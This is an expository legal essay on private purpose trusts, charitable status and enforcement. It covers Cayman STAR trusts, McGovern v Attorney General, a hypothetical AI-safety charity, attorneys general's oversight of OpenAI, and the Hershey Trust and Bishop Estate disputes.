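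A Delaware trust can hold a company's shares forever. Shares count as personal property even when the company owns land, so the 110-year limit on land does not apply to them. Mourant's *Cayman Permits Disapplication of Rule Against Perpetuities* confirms that STAR trusts have never had a time limit either.

Cayman law also removes most of the difficulties that defeated the rich man's trust for all humanity. A STAR trust can be for any number of people, for purposes, or for both. If its aims are uncertain, the deed can give someone the power to decide them, or a court can draw up a plan. The court can declare the trust void for uncertainty only if it cannot work out what the settlor generally intended. The rich man could therefore probably commit his £8 million to mankind in the Cayman Islands, provided he appointed an enforcer, although mankind would have no right to sue.

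### A Cayman trust for good newspapers

Suppose the grandfather who wanted to promote good newspapers puts $10 million into a Cayman STAR trust and appoints a retired editor as its enforcer. The trustee must be a licensed trust company, or include one. It must also take steps to make sure the grandfather understands who will be able to sue it. A trustee that accepts the money without taking those steps commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

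Two years later the trust company lends $2 million of the fund to a business that one of its own directors owns, and the business collapses. The editor can demand information from the trustee and copy the trust documents, so she finds the loan and sues. She has the same remedies as the child had against her aunt, but she uses them on behalf of the trust, and the $2 million goes back into the fund. She can also pursue anyone else who received the money, if a beneficiary of an ordinary trust could have done so. The trust normally covers her costs.

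A small newspaper that had hoped for a grant cannot bring this case. It is a beneficiary under Cayman Islands law because it might gain from the trust, but a beneficiary of a STAR trust has no standing and no enforceable right to the property.

The editor might never ask for the accounts, or might see the loan and do nothing. Unless the deed provides otherwise, she has a fiduciary duty to act responsibly so that the trust is properly carried out. The court can replace her if she is unable, unwilling or unfit to do her job, but only if a trustee or an enforcer asks it to. The sole trustee is the company that made the loan.

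If no suitable enforcer is in place, the trustee must apply to the court within 30 days, and it faces a $10,000 fine if it knowingly fails to do so. A dishonest trustee would therefore have to report that nobody is supervising it, and the fine for staying silent is only 0.5% of the missing $2 million. Prosecutors could charge the people responsible with theft if they had taken the money dishonestly, because Cayman criminal law treats the fund as belonging to others, but the police would first have to find out about it.

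The grandfather could have prevented much of this when he wrote the deed. He could have appointed two enforcers, since each can sue the other for neglect. Cayman law also lets the deed authorise any person, such as a journalists' union, to sue an idle enforcer. If he did neither, the small newspaper could do nothing.

He could also have made the position worse by giving an enforcer a right to sue without any duty to use it. If such an enforcer is also a beneficiary, the trustee need not ask the court for a replacement, however little the enforcer does. This rule is apparently based on the assumption that a person who may gain from the trust will look after it.

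### The friendly enforcer

A settlor can deliberately choose an enforcer who will never challenge the trustee, such as an old friend, a business partner or an employee. If the settlor also controls the trustee, the trust is mostly a formality. Critics regard this as the main weakness of these statutes. Hudson, an English trusts scholar whom Brown and Iwobi cite, warns that an appointed enforcer may hold too much delegated power.

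The usual answer is that a court can remove a bad enforcer. The Cayman and Delaware statutes allow this, but only if somebody with standing asks. A judge may also have little evidence for removal. It is hard to describe an enforcer as unwilling to act if they request the accounts every year, even if they accept whatever the trustee sends back.

Defenders of STAR trusts can point to recent cases in which enforcers were active. Collas Crill's *STAR enforcer* (2025), by the lawyer Andrew Peedom, argues that two of them strengthen the reputation of the enforcer's office. In *AA v JTC* (2024), an enforcer asked the court to approve an important instruction to the trustee about its rights as a shareholder. The court held that an enforcer could seek its approval just as a trustee can, and it approved the instruction.

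In the other case, over the G Trust, two brothers ran a family business whose shares were in a Hong Kong discretionary trust. One brother died suddenly, and the other arranged for the shares to move to a Cayman STAR trust. The widow challenged the transfer in Hong Kong. She and her daughters later broke the Cayman court's confidentiality orders, and the enforcer asked the judge to make them pay other parties' costs. The judge refused, but he did not let them recover their own costs of two hearings from the fund. In 2025 he praised the enforcer for encouraging a settlement.

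Both enforcers acted, but neither was suing a trustee for breach of trust. The G Trust also shows that a family member can lose the right to enforce a trust in a move to the Cayman Islands. The widow was a beneficiary of both trusts, but only the enforcer had standing to enforce the STAR trust, as Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) confirms. If a trust had only a purpose, such as good newspapers, and no rich relatives were involved, even fewer people would be ready to pay for litigation.

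Delaware's default rules seem more open, but the trust deed can override them. A person with an interest in the trust's purpose beyond that of the general public can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer. A newspaper that depended on the trust might qualify. Under the 2025 amendments, however, the deed can take away this right to petition and give one person the sole right to enforce the trust. The enforcer is a fiduciary unless the deed provides otherwise. A settlor who wants a friendly enforcer can therefore make that person very hard to replace.

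A friendly enforcer can also help to change the purpose. Delaware allows changes to a trust by agreement while the settlor is alive. If the trust has no beneficiaries, any serving enforcer must normally consent or state in writing that they don't object, but nobody needs to ask the people the purpose was meant to help.

If the enforcer resigns or dies and the deed provides no way to find a successor, a law that Delaware passed in July 2026 lets the trust's beneficiaries fill the post by unanimous agreement (Morris Nichols, *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update*, 2026). A pure purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone must go to the Court of Chancery, and section 3556 does not require the trustee to do so.

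Bermuda has the best protection of the four against a friendly enforcer. Its court can hear anyone with a sufficient interest even if the deed appoints an enforcer, and its attorney general can apply to the court if nobody else will. This gives the settlor less control, which may be why a settlor with something to hide would prefer another jurisdiction.

### Should England follow Scotland?

Brown and Iwobi want Parliament to make private purpose trusts valid in England, and point to Scotland's Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024. The Scottish Law Commission, which advised on the reform, took the STAR trust as its model but used the name "supervisor" after complaints about the word "enforcer". A supervisor is a fiduciary, cannot also be a trustee, and can get information and sue much as a beneficiary can. Any person with an interest in the purpose can also ask a court to order the trustees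 to fulfil it, so the small newspaper would have a better chance of getting such an order in Scotland than in the Cayman Islands.

Supporters of reform argue partly that people already want these trusts. In a survey of English solicitors by the academic James Brown, 53% had received requests for private purpose trusts in wills. Lenders and family businesses might use them too, and a landowner could set aside money to clean up contaminated ground without having to name a beneficiary. Supporters also dispute that the beneficiary principle is as old and firm as judges have claimed. Paul Baxendale-Walker counted 65 English cases in which courts had upheld purpose trusts.

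However, Scotland had less to change. Scots law never had England's rule against perpetuities, and it already allowed trusts for public purposes that were not charitable. It also does not divide ownership between trustee and beneficiary as English law does. English reformers would have to decide how long a purpose trust could last and whose creditors could reach the money.

Alexandra Braun, a critic of the Scottish reform, shares Lionel Smith's concern about creditors, and the popularity of purpose trusts does not answer it. Brown and Iwobi reply that Scottish trusts must still be lawful and consistent with public policy, and that a court can redirect the money if the purpose becomes impossible or inappropriate. Those rules may deal with a foolish purpose, but they do little to protect creditors when the purpose is sensible.

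They also acknowledge that the Scottish Act sets no specific penalty for a supervisor who does nothing, and does not make clear to whom the supervisor owes a duty when there are no beneficiaries. An English statute could reduce the problem by letting the attorney general act as a last resort, as in Bermuda, and by preventing the deed from excluding people with a real interest in the purpose.

England is unlikely to legislate soon. The Law Commission's wider project on trusts stopped in 2023 because other work took priority, not because the Commission had decided against purpose trusts. Law reformers in Singapore and lawyers in Hong Kong have recommended similar legislation, but neither had passed any by 2025. For now, an English settlor who wants a lasting trust for a non-charitable purpose has to use another jurisdiction's law.

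## Trusts for mankind that must qualify as charities: McGovern v Attorney General

If a trust's purpose is charitable, the attorney general can sue the trustees, so an English settlor does not need a foreign trust. A charitable trust can also last forever and pays little tax. The rich man who wants to put £8 million in trust for mankind should therefore first ask whether his trust could be a charity.

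### What counts as charitable

Under the *Charities Act 2011*, every purpose of a charity in England and Wales must fit one of thirteen descriptions and be for the public benefit. The descriptions include relieving poverty and advancing education, religion, health, science, human rights and animal welfare. The thirteenth covers purposes similar to those the law already accepts, so judges can still add new ones.

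The list of charitable purposes grew out of a statute of 1601, which mentioned schools, bridges and ports as well as help for the poor. In 1891 Lord Macnaghten sorted the accepted purposes into four groups: poverty, education, religion and other purposes beneficial to the community. Lawyers still use his groups, especially in countries that have not rewritten the law by statute.

Public benefit depends on who can benefit as well as on the kind of benefit. In *Oppenheim v Tobacco Securities Trust Co Ltd* (1950), the House of Lords considered a trust to educate the children of employees of a group of tobacco companies. The group had more than 110,000 employees, but the judges held that they were not a section of the public because all they had in common was an employer. A trust for a school for the children of one small town would have met the public benefit requirement, even though it would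 have helped far fewer people.

A trust for all humanity meets this part of the test easily because it excludes nobody. The number of people who might benefit, which would make a private trust unworkable, is not a problem for a charitable one.

### "Charitable or benevolent"

Caleb Diplock, a wealthy man from Sussex, died in 1936. In his will, he told his executors to give the rest of his estate to charitable institutions or "other charitable or benevolent object or objects in England", as they chose. They gave more than £250,000 to about 140 institutions, all of them charitable. Some distant relatives then learned that the "or" in "charitable or benevolent" might make the whole gift void.

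In *Chichester Diocesan Fund & Board of Finance (Incorporated) v Simpson* (1944), the House of Lords held by four votes to one that Diplock's gift for "charitable or benevolent" objects was void, because his will allowed the executors to spend everything on benevolent objects that were not legally charitable. It made no difference that they had not done so. Lord Macmillan said that the gift would have been valid if Diplock had written "charitable and benevolent".

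Lord Simonds based the rule on what a court can carry out. Judges can tell whether a purpose is charitable by comparing it with the 1601 list and the cases that followed, but "what is benevolent the court knows not". The same defect defeated Ann Cracherode's gift to the Bishop of Durham, and Simonds cited her case.

Lord Wright, who dissented, doubted that "charitable" was so much clearer. Judges had accepted as charitable an old grant of pasture for villagers who could afford to buy three cows, and an earlier judge had said that probably "not one man in a thousand" understood the word's legal meaning. Wright thought that Diplock had used two overlapping words for one class of good causes, and that is surely what Diplock meant. Scottish courts had upheld similar gifts, and the attorney general argued that this one was valid too.

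The charities had already received the money. *Return Sought*, a 1941 newspaper report in Papers Past, describes writs to recover it from them. In a later case, the House of Lords held that the relatives could claim it back.

Modern drafters still make Diplock's mistake. In *Attorney-General of the Cayman Islands v Wahr-Hansen* (2000), the Privy Council held that a trust that could support any organisation working for the public good was not charitable, because a purpose can benefit the public without being charitable.

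### Amnesty International's trust

Amnesty International, founded in 1961, campaigns for prisoners of conscience and against torture and the death penalty. In 1977, the year it won the Nobel Peace Prize, its British trustees set up a trust with £100 and applied to register it as a charity. The Charity Commission refused, and the trustees appealed to the High Court, where the tax authorities opposed them.

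In *McGovern v Attorney General* (1982), Mr Justice Slade considered each of the several purposes listed in the deed. The Philanthropist's *Case Comment* (1983) reproduces them.

| Purpose in the deed | Mr Justice Slade's view |
|---|---|
| Helping needy prisoners of conscience, former prisoners and their families | Charitable, as relief of poverty |
| Trying to secure the release of prisoners of conscience | Political, because it meant putting pressure on foreign governments |
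| Ending torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment | Political, because it meant changing foreign laws |
| Researching human rights | Charitable by itself, but here it served the political purposes |
| Publishing the research, keeping a public library and making films | Charitable by itself, but here it served the political purposes |

The whole trust failed because two of its purposes were political, and a charity's purposes must all be charitable. The trustees could not keep the parts that helped poor families.

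Amnesty's lawyers had tried to prevent this by ending the deed with a clause that restricted its purposes to those "which are charitable according to the law of the United Kingdom". Slade found the wording unclear. He decided that it only required the trustees to follow British charity law when they worked abroad, so it could not save a political purpose.

His definition of a political purpose covers supporting a party, changing the law, and reversing a government's policy or decisions. It applies to foreign laws and governments as well as British ones. A charity may still use political methods if they remain secondary. A cancer charity can lobby for a law that would make research easier, but it cannot exist mainly to get that law passed.

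After McGovern, Amnesty put work that the law accepted as charitable into a separate company. The company's chairman, Lord Hoffmann, was one of the judges who ruled in 1998 that the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet had no immunity from arrest. Because Amnesty had taken part in the Pinochet case, the House of Lords set the ruling aside and heard the case again.

### Slade's reasons

Slade relied on Lord Parker, who said in 1917 that a court had "no means of judging" whether a proposed change in the law would benefit the public, and so could not call the purpose charitable. Slade thought a judge would also need to know all the consequences of a change in another country's law, both there and internationally.

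*Advocating law reform or government policy change as valid charitable purposes* (Wilde, 2024) sets out Slade's other concerns. Judges would be doing Parliament's job if they endorsed a new law, or the government's if they endorsed a new policy. Approving a campaign against a foreign state could cause diplomatic trouble. The public might also stop trusting judges to be impartial, and the attorney general might have to enforce a controversial trust.

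Lord Parker's argument is the weakest of these. The legal scholar L. A. Sheridan remarked that few people are better qualified than judges to assess a change in the law. The Philanthropist points out that English judges had decided that promoting the music of Frederick Delius was for the public benefit. It's hard to believe that they could decide that but not whether abolishing torture would benefit the public.

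Lord Porter had already objected to the political rule in 1947, when the House of Lords applied it to a society that wanted to ban experiments on live animals. *Murky Waters, Muddled Thinking*, a speech published by the New Zealand courts, quotes his dissent. He could not accept that the campaign against slavery would have stopped being charitable when its supporters asked for a change in the law. He said that would be "to neglect substance for form".

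The concern about enforcement is harder to dismiss. Suppose a charity existed to repeal a tax that the government had just introduced, and its trustees lost interest. The attorney general, who is a member of that government, would be responsible for making them campaign against the tax.

### The Human Dignity Trust

Parliament has since added human rights to the list of charitable purposes, but the rule against political purposes remains. Under that rule, the association in *Hanchett-Stamford* was not a charity because it wanted Parliament to ban performances by animals. If it had been a charity, its £2 million could not have passed to its last member.

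The Human Dignity Trust qualified as a charity despite the rule in McGovern. It helps people in countries that criminalise private, consensual sex between adults of the same sex, mainly by supporting court cases. The Charity Commission initially refused to register it in 2013, saying its aims were vague and it wanted to change foreign laws.

In *Human Dignity Trust v Charity Commission* (2014), the First-tier Tribunal (Charity) reversed that decision. If a country's constitution guarantees privacy but its older criminal code punishes gay men, a lawyer who asks its supreme court to strike down the code is relying on a higher law that the country already has. The tribunal held that this was enforcing the law, and so different from Amnesty's attempt to change it. Persuading that country's parliament to repeal the code would still be a political purpose.

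The tribunal also explained that, to meet the public benefit test, a charity working abroad must have a purpose that benefits the public in the countries where it works and would be charitable in England. There must also be no public policy objection. There was none here, because the British government already supported international efforts to protect gay people's rights.

The decision does not bind other courts or tribunals. It also depends on the foreign country having accepted the right and given a court power to enforce it, so the trust could do little in a dictatorship without such a court.

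### Aid/Watch

Australia's highest court went further in *Aid/Watch Incorporated v Commissioner of Taxation* (2010). Aid/Watch researched Australia's foreign aid and campaigned to make it more effective and less harmful to the environment. The tax commissioner withdrew its charitable status in 2006. A lower court agreed because Aid/Watch's main activity was trying to influence the government, even though its ultimate concern was poverty.

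The High Court of Australia restored the status by five votes to two. The majority first questioned how old the English rule was. Lord Parker cited only one case, from 1828, about a trust to distribute a treatise by French bishops on the supremacy of the Pope. That trust failed because English law then treated such gifts as superstitious, a reason unrelated to changing the law.

They then answered his main argument. Australia's constitution provides for elected government, which cannot work unless people can argue about laws and policies. Public debate about how best to relieve poverty through aid is therefore valuable in itself. A court can recognise this without deciding whether Aid/Watch is right about any particular programme.

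The majority did not decide whether encouraging debate on every other government activity would also be charitable, and they left open the possibility of rejecting a purpose because of its particular aims or methods. But they held that Australia has no general rule, like the one in *McGovern*, against political purposes. One of the two dissenting judges also rejected an outright ban.

### A trust to "ensure that AI benefits all of humanity"

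Suppose the rich man puts his £8 million into a trust "to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity". Half of the income is for research into making AI systems safe, and half is for a campaign to make companies test their systems before release.

The first difficulty is that a judge would probably find the word "benefits" too wide. It would let a trustee fund software that helps businesses file their accounts or makes films cheaper to produce. Many people would gain, but neither purpose is obviously charitable. English judges have upheld general gifts for the people of a parish or town, but the Privy Council refused in *Wahr-Hansen* to extend those decisions to gifts for humanity. A safer deed would describe the work itself, such as advancing the science of AI safety and educating the public about it.

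The campaign is a more serious problem because, under *McGovern*, it would be a main purpose and a political one. It would also put the research at risk if the trustees were meant to use the results to support the campaign. The rich man could put the research and the campaign in separate trusts. Slade, by then in the Court of Appeal, repeated in *In re Koeppler's Will Trusts* (1986) that Amnesty's research would have been charitable on its own. In the same case, the court upheld a gift for conferences at which experts exchanged views without promoting a political position.

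Wilde proposes another solution, arguing that a charity can exist to work out and recommend changes to the law if it starts from a politically neutral position. When such a charity is founded, it has no proposal for a judge to assess, and the public benefits from having the question studied properly. His example is a couple who lose a child to drugs and pay for expert research into drugs law. The trustees could publish their findings and then press for whatever changes they recommend.

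On this view, the rich man could pay for a study of whether governments should require safety tests, but not for a campaign that assumed they should. He couldn't fund such a campaign even if it promoted someone else's carefully researched proposal. No English court has yet approved a charity on this basis. Founders of an institute on AI law often have firm views about AI already, so its neutrality could be hard to prove.

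The rich man would have an easier time in the United States. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, says that a trust to change the law by lawful means can be charitable, but a trust to help a political party win cannot. Federal tax law is stricter, and a charity loses its exemption if trying to influence legislation becomes a "substantial part" of what it does. A trust for his campaign could therefore be charitable under state law and still lose its tax exemption.

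### The attorney general as protector of charities

*The Attorney General's Role In Relation To Charities* quotes the textbook *Tudor on Charities*, which traces the attorney general's role to the feudal system that followed the Norman conquest. The king was lord of all his subjects and had a duty to watch over those who could not protect themselves. Lawyers call the Crown in this role *parens patriae*, Latin for parent of the country. Lord Eldon, who had decided the bishop's appeal, explained in 1818 that the king had to protect property given to charity and the attorney general carried out this duty in court.

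If the aunt had bought her car with money left to train poor students as journalists, the attorney general could have sought most of the orders available to the child. The court could also make a scheme, a set of rules for running the charity or using its money. Any money the aunt repaid would go back to training journalists.

The attorney general also has to be involved in many cases that someone else starts. Hansard's *HC Deb 01 July 1999 vol 334 c248W* (1999) records the Solicitor-General telling Parliament that this is necessary whenever the charity's purposes need separate representation, for example because the trustees have a conflicting interest. In *Stanway v Attorney-General* (2000), Sir Richard Scott said the attorney general's function was to tell the court where the public interest lay "as he sees it". The attorney general has a good deal of freedom to decide what the public's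 interests are.

### The Charity Commission

In England and Wales, the Charity Commission does most of the everyday supervision of charities. It keeps the register and can require charities to produce documents. If it opens a formal inquiry and finds misconduct, it can suspend trustees or act to protect the property. It can also remove a trustee without going to court.

The Commission can also bring the same kinds of lawsuit as the attorney general, apart from some differences over winding up charities. But under the *Charities Act 2011* it needs the attorney general's agreement each time.

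The Charity Commission also needs the attorney general's consent to put a legal question to the charity tribunal. According to the Law Gazette, it had to ask for this consent in 2017 before it could refer a dispute with the Royal Albert Hall. The hall is a charity, but people who own seats in it can control its council. The Commission wanted the hall to change this, and the hall accused it of overreach.

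### Can anyone else sue?

A private person can sometimes bring "charity proceedings", the Act's term for a lawsuit about how a charity is run. The charity itself, its trustees and any "person interested" in it can bring them. For a local charity, any two people who live in the area can sue together. This rule does not cover a charity for all humanity, because such a charity is not local.

If a student wins a place on the journalism course and loses it because the aunt has spent the money, she probably counts as a person interested in the charity, which the courts say requires a greater or different interest in it than the general public has. She still needs the Commission's permission to sue. The Commission must normally refuse if it can deal with the problem itself, but she can then ask a High Court judge for permission. Law Journals' *Park v Cho & ors*, a report of a 2014 case, traces the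 need for permission to a statute of 1853.

An ordinary person would find it much harder to sue a charity set up to benefit humanity. Everyone stands to benefit, so nobody can easily show a greater interest than anyone else. A scientist whom the charity had promised a grant might be able to sue, but someone who only feared that the charity was making AI more dangerous probably could not.

That person could instead ask to bring a relator action, a lawsuit in the attorney general's name that a private person, the relator, starts and pays for. The action needs the attorney general's consent but not the Commission's permission. Izard was the relator in Lord Eldon's 1818 case, *The Attorney-General, at The Relation of W Izard v Brown*.

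A refusal is very hard to challenge. In 1977 the attorney general refused to let John Gouriet sue in the office's name to stop postal workers from boycotting mail to South Africa. The House of Lords held that no court could review this decision. Lord Fraser thought the remedy for a bad refusal was political, because the attorney general answers to Parliament (UK Human Rights Blog, *Attorney General's refusal of a fiat to seek a fresh inquest*, 2025). So a relator with overwhelming evidence that trustees are stealing from a charity might still never get a hearing.

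### California and Delaware

American states adopted the English idea that an attorney general protects charities. The states that matter most for OpenAI are California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

California's attorney general has primary responsibility under state law for supervising charities. Most must register with the attorney general's office and report to it every year. The attorney general can investigate charities and take them to court, and can examine the affairs of a charitable corporation at any time. A charitable corporation must also notify the attorney general before selling substantially all of its assets. A director, officer or member, or anyone to whom the attorney general grants relator status, can also sue over a breach of charitable trust.

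Delaware's attorney general has fewer routine powers over charities and relies more on the inherited duty to protect them. The office can sue in the Court of Chancery if directors depart from a charity's purpose. A state statute also lets it ask that court to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its powers. The office can do this on its own initiative or at the request of a suitable relator.

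Other people can try to persuade an attorney general to act. In 2025 more than fifty Californian organisations petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, about OpenAI's plan to restructure. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* lists their demands. They wanted Bonta to stop the plan until he had valued the non-profit's assets and ordered OpenAI to transfer that value to independent non-profits. They estimated the assets were worth up to $300 billion.

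The coalition had a precedent from the 1990s, when non-profit health companies in California became businesses and attorneys general made sure that their charitable value stayed with the public. One result was the California Wellness Foundation, created from the charitable assets of the insurer HealthNet. But the coalition could only petition Bonta to use his powers, and later that year he and his Delaware counterpart reached an agreement with OpenAI instead. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI himself.

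### When a charity's purpose fails

A charity can outlive its purpose, as when the hospital it supports closes or scientists cure the disease it was set up to study. A court can then often redirect the money to a similar charitable purpose instead of returning it to the settlor's family. This doctrine is known as cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible".

Courts applying the cy-près doctrine have not always kept close to the donor's purpose. In 1754 Lord Hardwicke considered a gift to teach the Jewish religion, which English law then treated as charitable but would not enforce. The money instead paid for an Anglican minister and for teaching children Christianity.

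The *Charities Act 2011* gives modern judges more guidance. A court or the Charity Commission can change a purpose that has become harmful to the community, or is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money, even if it is still possible to carry out. In choosing the new purpose, they must consider the spirit of the gift, the value of staying close to the original purpose, and current social and economic conditions.

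If the rich man's trust funded one method of testing AI systems and newer systems made that method useless, the trustees would have a duty to seek a better use for the money. They could not change the purpose just because they preferred another one. His heirs usually could not claim the money, unlike the heirs in the case of the trust for good newspapers. His heirs might have a claim if the purpose had been impossible from the start and he had cared only about that project.

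A large sum can depend on the choice of a new purpose. In 1928 an anonymous donor gave £500,000 to a fund that was to grow until it could pay off Britain's entire national debt. By 2022 the fund held about £600 million, but the debt was more than £2 trillion and the fund had no realistic chance of paying it off. XXIV's *Private Client Update* (2022) reports that the trustee wanted to use the money to support a range of charitable causes in the United Kingdom, while the attorney general wanted to pay off as much of the debt as the fund would cover.

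The judge chose the attorney general's plan, which was plainly closer to what the donor had wanted. But the attorney general, who protects charities, had asked for £600 million of charitable money to reduce the government's own debt.

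## The Hershey Trust and the Bishop Estate: when the only enforcer is a politician

American attorneys general can have a different conflict of interest from the one in the British national debt case. Voters elect most of them, and some later run for governor, so a lawsuit over a charity can also help a campaign. Pennsylvania's attorney general intervened in the Hershey Trust's affairs in 2002, three months before an election. In Hawaii, successive attorneys general left the Bishop Estate, an even richer charity, alone for years.

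### The school that owned a chocolate company

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, and his wife Catherine had no children. In 1909 they created a trust to run a boarding school for orphan boys in Derry Township, Pennsylvania, where he had built a factory and a town around it. In 1918, after Catherine's death, he gave the trust his shares in the chocolate company, then worth about $60 million. The school now also takes girls, and needy children whose parents are alive.

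By 2002 the trust was worth about $5.8 billion, 57% of it in Hershey shares. It owned about a third of the company but had 77% of the votes, because most of its shares carried extra voting rights. Its trustee was the Hershey Trust Company, which the trust itself owned. The trust company's directors also managed the school, so no outside owner could replace them.

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) describes what happened next almost day by day. In December 2001, the attorney general's office reportedly urged the directors to diversify the trust's investments, since one company's bad luck could ruin the school. The directors then asked the company to look for a buyer. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on July 25, 2002.

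Residents held a rally and put up yard signs to protest the sale, and former directors spoke out against it. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was the Republican candidate for governor that November. He and his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, opposed the sale. In August Fisher asked the Orphans' Court, the local court that supervised the trust, to require its approval for any sale.

At a hearing on September 3, Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of the company, testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and close plants. The next day Judge Warren Morgan ordered the directors not to commit to a sale until he had decided the case.

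### Did the court protect the pupils or the town?

In the main opinion on appeal, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, Colins (2002) attached Morgan's reasons. Morgan began from the rule that the public is the real beneficiary of a charitable trust and that the attorney general represents the public. He concluded that an attorney general could ask whether a trustee's decision was "inimical to the public interest", even if the trust deed allowed it. He found that a sale would probably harm the company's employees and Derry Township. A sale would be irreversible, whereas an injunction would only delay it.

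The directors answered that the public benefits from a school trust through the school. The deed required them to spend the income on the school and gave them full power to invest the trust's funds. It did not require them to keep anyone employed at the factory.

This was the better argument, because the public's interest in any charity is in having its purpose carried out. On Morgan's reasoning, a cancer charity that wanted to sell a farm might first have to show that the sale would not hurt the nearby village.

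Morgan also noted that the school's income had exceeded its costs in almost every year of its history. In 1999 the trust had $750 million in accumulated income, and its officers asked the court to let them spend some of it on a research institute because they had more than the school needed. Pennsylvania law did not specifically require trusts as old as this one to diversify. Morgan therefore thought the sale might be an abuse of the directors' discretion. But these points suggest only that the pupils could manage without a sale, and he did not find that a sale would harm them.

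The appeal court upheld the injunction by four votes to one on September 18. Colins asked only whether Morgan had "apparently reasonable grounds" for granting it, and did not decide whether the attorney general could protect the town in this way. Judge Pellegrini dissented, arguing that the attorney general was not a co-trustee and had to tie his intervention to the founder's wishes, because otherwise he could take part in the decisions of every charity in the state.

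Late the night before, the directors had already voted ten to seven to reject every bid, including one of $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, which had promised to keep the local factories open.

That November, Pennsylvania passed a law that favoured the town. Trustees of a charity that owns an important local business must now consider how an investment decision would affect the community. Before a charity sells a controlling stake in a public company that it received from its founder, its trustees must notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees. If the attorney general objects, the trustees have to prove that the sale is necessary.

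Fisher ran television advertisements claiming he had saved more than 6,000 jobs, but he lost the election by almost ten percentage points. A week later he announced that ten directors would leave the board, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. All four new directors came from central Pennsylvania.

### What the blocked sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff used the company's share price to estimate the cost of blocking the sale. They reasoned that if the directors had been using their control of the company well, news that they might give it up should not have raised the share price much.

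They used an event study, which separates the effect of news from ordinary market movements. They measured how Hershey's shares had moved in relation to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the 100 trading days before the news. From this they calculated how much the shares should have moved on each later day. The difference between that figure and the actual movement is the "abnormal return".

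| Event in 2002 | Closing price the day before | Closing price that day | Change expected from the market | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News of the sale, July 25 | $62.50 | $78.30 | −0.2% | +25.5% |
| Injunction, September 4 | $75.60 | $72.51 | +0.6% | −4.7% |
| First trading day after the sale was off, September 18 | $73.81 | $65.00 | −0.2% | −11.8% |

Because Klick and Sitkoff had only one company to study, they had to rule out chance. They ran the same calculation on 600 other days chosen at random and found that movements as large as those on July 25 and September 18 were extremely rare. The evidence for the injunction's effect is weaker, because the fall on September 4 was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level on this test, and the shares recovered part of it the next day.

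Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders $2.7 billion, of which the trust's share was about $850 million. Both figures look too high, because Klick and Sitkoff applied the 25.5% rise in the share price to the company's value after the rise, about $10.7 billion, instead of its value the day before. Using the earlier value, the gain was about $2.2 billion and the trust's share about $700 million, which is still roughly $55,000 for each resident of the town.

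The study cannot show why investors thought the company was worth more without the trust. The directors may have supervised the company's managers badly or made them too cautious, or investors may have expected a buyer to overpay. Klick and Sitkoff answer that, whichever explanation is right, the trust could have taken the money and did not.

It is less clear that the pupils lost $700 million. The trust already had more income than it spent, and the school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963. More money would have helped children only if the directors had found a way to spend it on them. The more definite harm was that the school still depended heavily on one company.

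The study also does not measure what the workers and the town would have lost. August Memmi, who sat on Derry Township's board of supervisors, said in Florida Trend's *Business Beat* that his parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey, and that "if Hershey goes away, we lose that identity." That would have been a real loss, but the trust did not exist to prevent it. The trust's control did not guarantee local jobs either. In 2007 the company announced layoffs, plant closures in the United States and a new factory in Mexico.

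### The former pupils who could not sue

The school's alumni association had complained about the directors for years before the sale. According to Quimbee's case summary, *In re Milton Hershey School and Hershey Trust Company*, Milton Hershey ordered the association's creation in 1930. Around 1990 its members came to believe the trust was not using its money to help orphans as he had intended. They took this to the attorney general's office, which investigated and agreed. This led to a 2002 agreement on how the directors would run the school and the trust.

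The agreement was modified in 2003, and the association sued to restore the original terms. An intermediate court held that it could sue, but the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania unanimously reversed in *In re Milton Hershey School* (2006). The deed did not name the association, and former pupils stop being beneficiaries when they leave the school.

The association had first gone to the attorney general's office for help, but the attorney general, the trust company and the school all appealed against its right to sue. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Alumni Denied Right to Challenge School* (2007) reports that attorneys general from several other states also urged the court to keep the alumni out.

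### How the Bishop Estate chose its trustees

When Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a great-granddaughter of King Kamehameha the Great, died in 1884, she left about a tenth of the land in the Kingdom of Hawaii in trust for what became the Kamehameha Schools. *United States* (1998), an overview in a journal of non-profit law, values her estate at about $10 billion, including a tenth of the bank Goldman Sachs.

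Her will asked the justices of the Supreme Court to choose the five trustees. The justices kept choosing them after the kingdom had become an American state, and said they did so as private individuals. The same justices heard the estate's lawsuits. *Broken Trust* (King, Kekumano and colleagues, 1997) counted at least 18 appearances before the court in 13 years.

The justices owed their own positions partly to politicians. The governor chose them from lists drawn up by a commission. The governor, the speaker of the state House, the president of the state Senate and the chief justice all appointed members of that commission. The trustees in the years before 1997 included a former speaker, a former Senate president, a former chief justice and a former chairman of the commission. When Walter Heen, a judge who later helped write *Broken Trust*, applied to join the Supreme Court, a member of the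 commission asked him what kind of person he might choose as a trustee.

One trustee, Oswald Stender, got the job because the justices could not agree on anyone else. They telephoned him, and when he arrived ten minutes later they told him he was a trustee. Many people thought he was the best of the five.

The Bishop Estate's trustees each received about $900,000 a year. The will did not mention pay, and the trustees relied on a formula in state law. Over a three-year period that a court-appointed reviewer examined, the estate's total return was minus 1%.

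The will also required the trustees to spend the estate's income every year. They never spent more than about $70 million a year on the schools and other charitable work, less than 1% of the estate's value, even though about ten children applied for each place. The trustees moved $350 million of unspent income into the estate's capital without recording the transfer in their minutes or explaining it in the accounts.

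### Eight years of warnings

In 1989, long before anyone tried to remove them, the trustees invested more than $2 million of their own money in a Texas gas venture in which the estate also invested. The estate's stake grew to $85 million, of which the estate's lawyer expected to recover at most $20 million. A court told the trustees never to invest personally in the estate's deals again, but left them in office.

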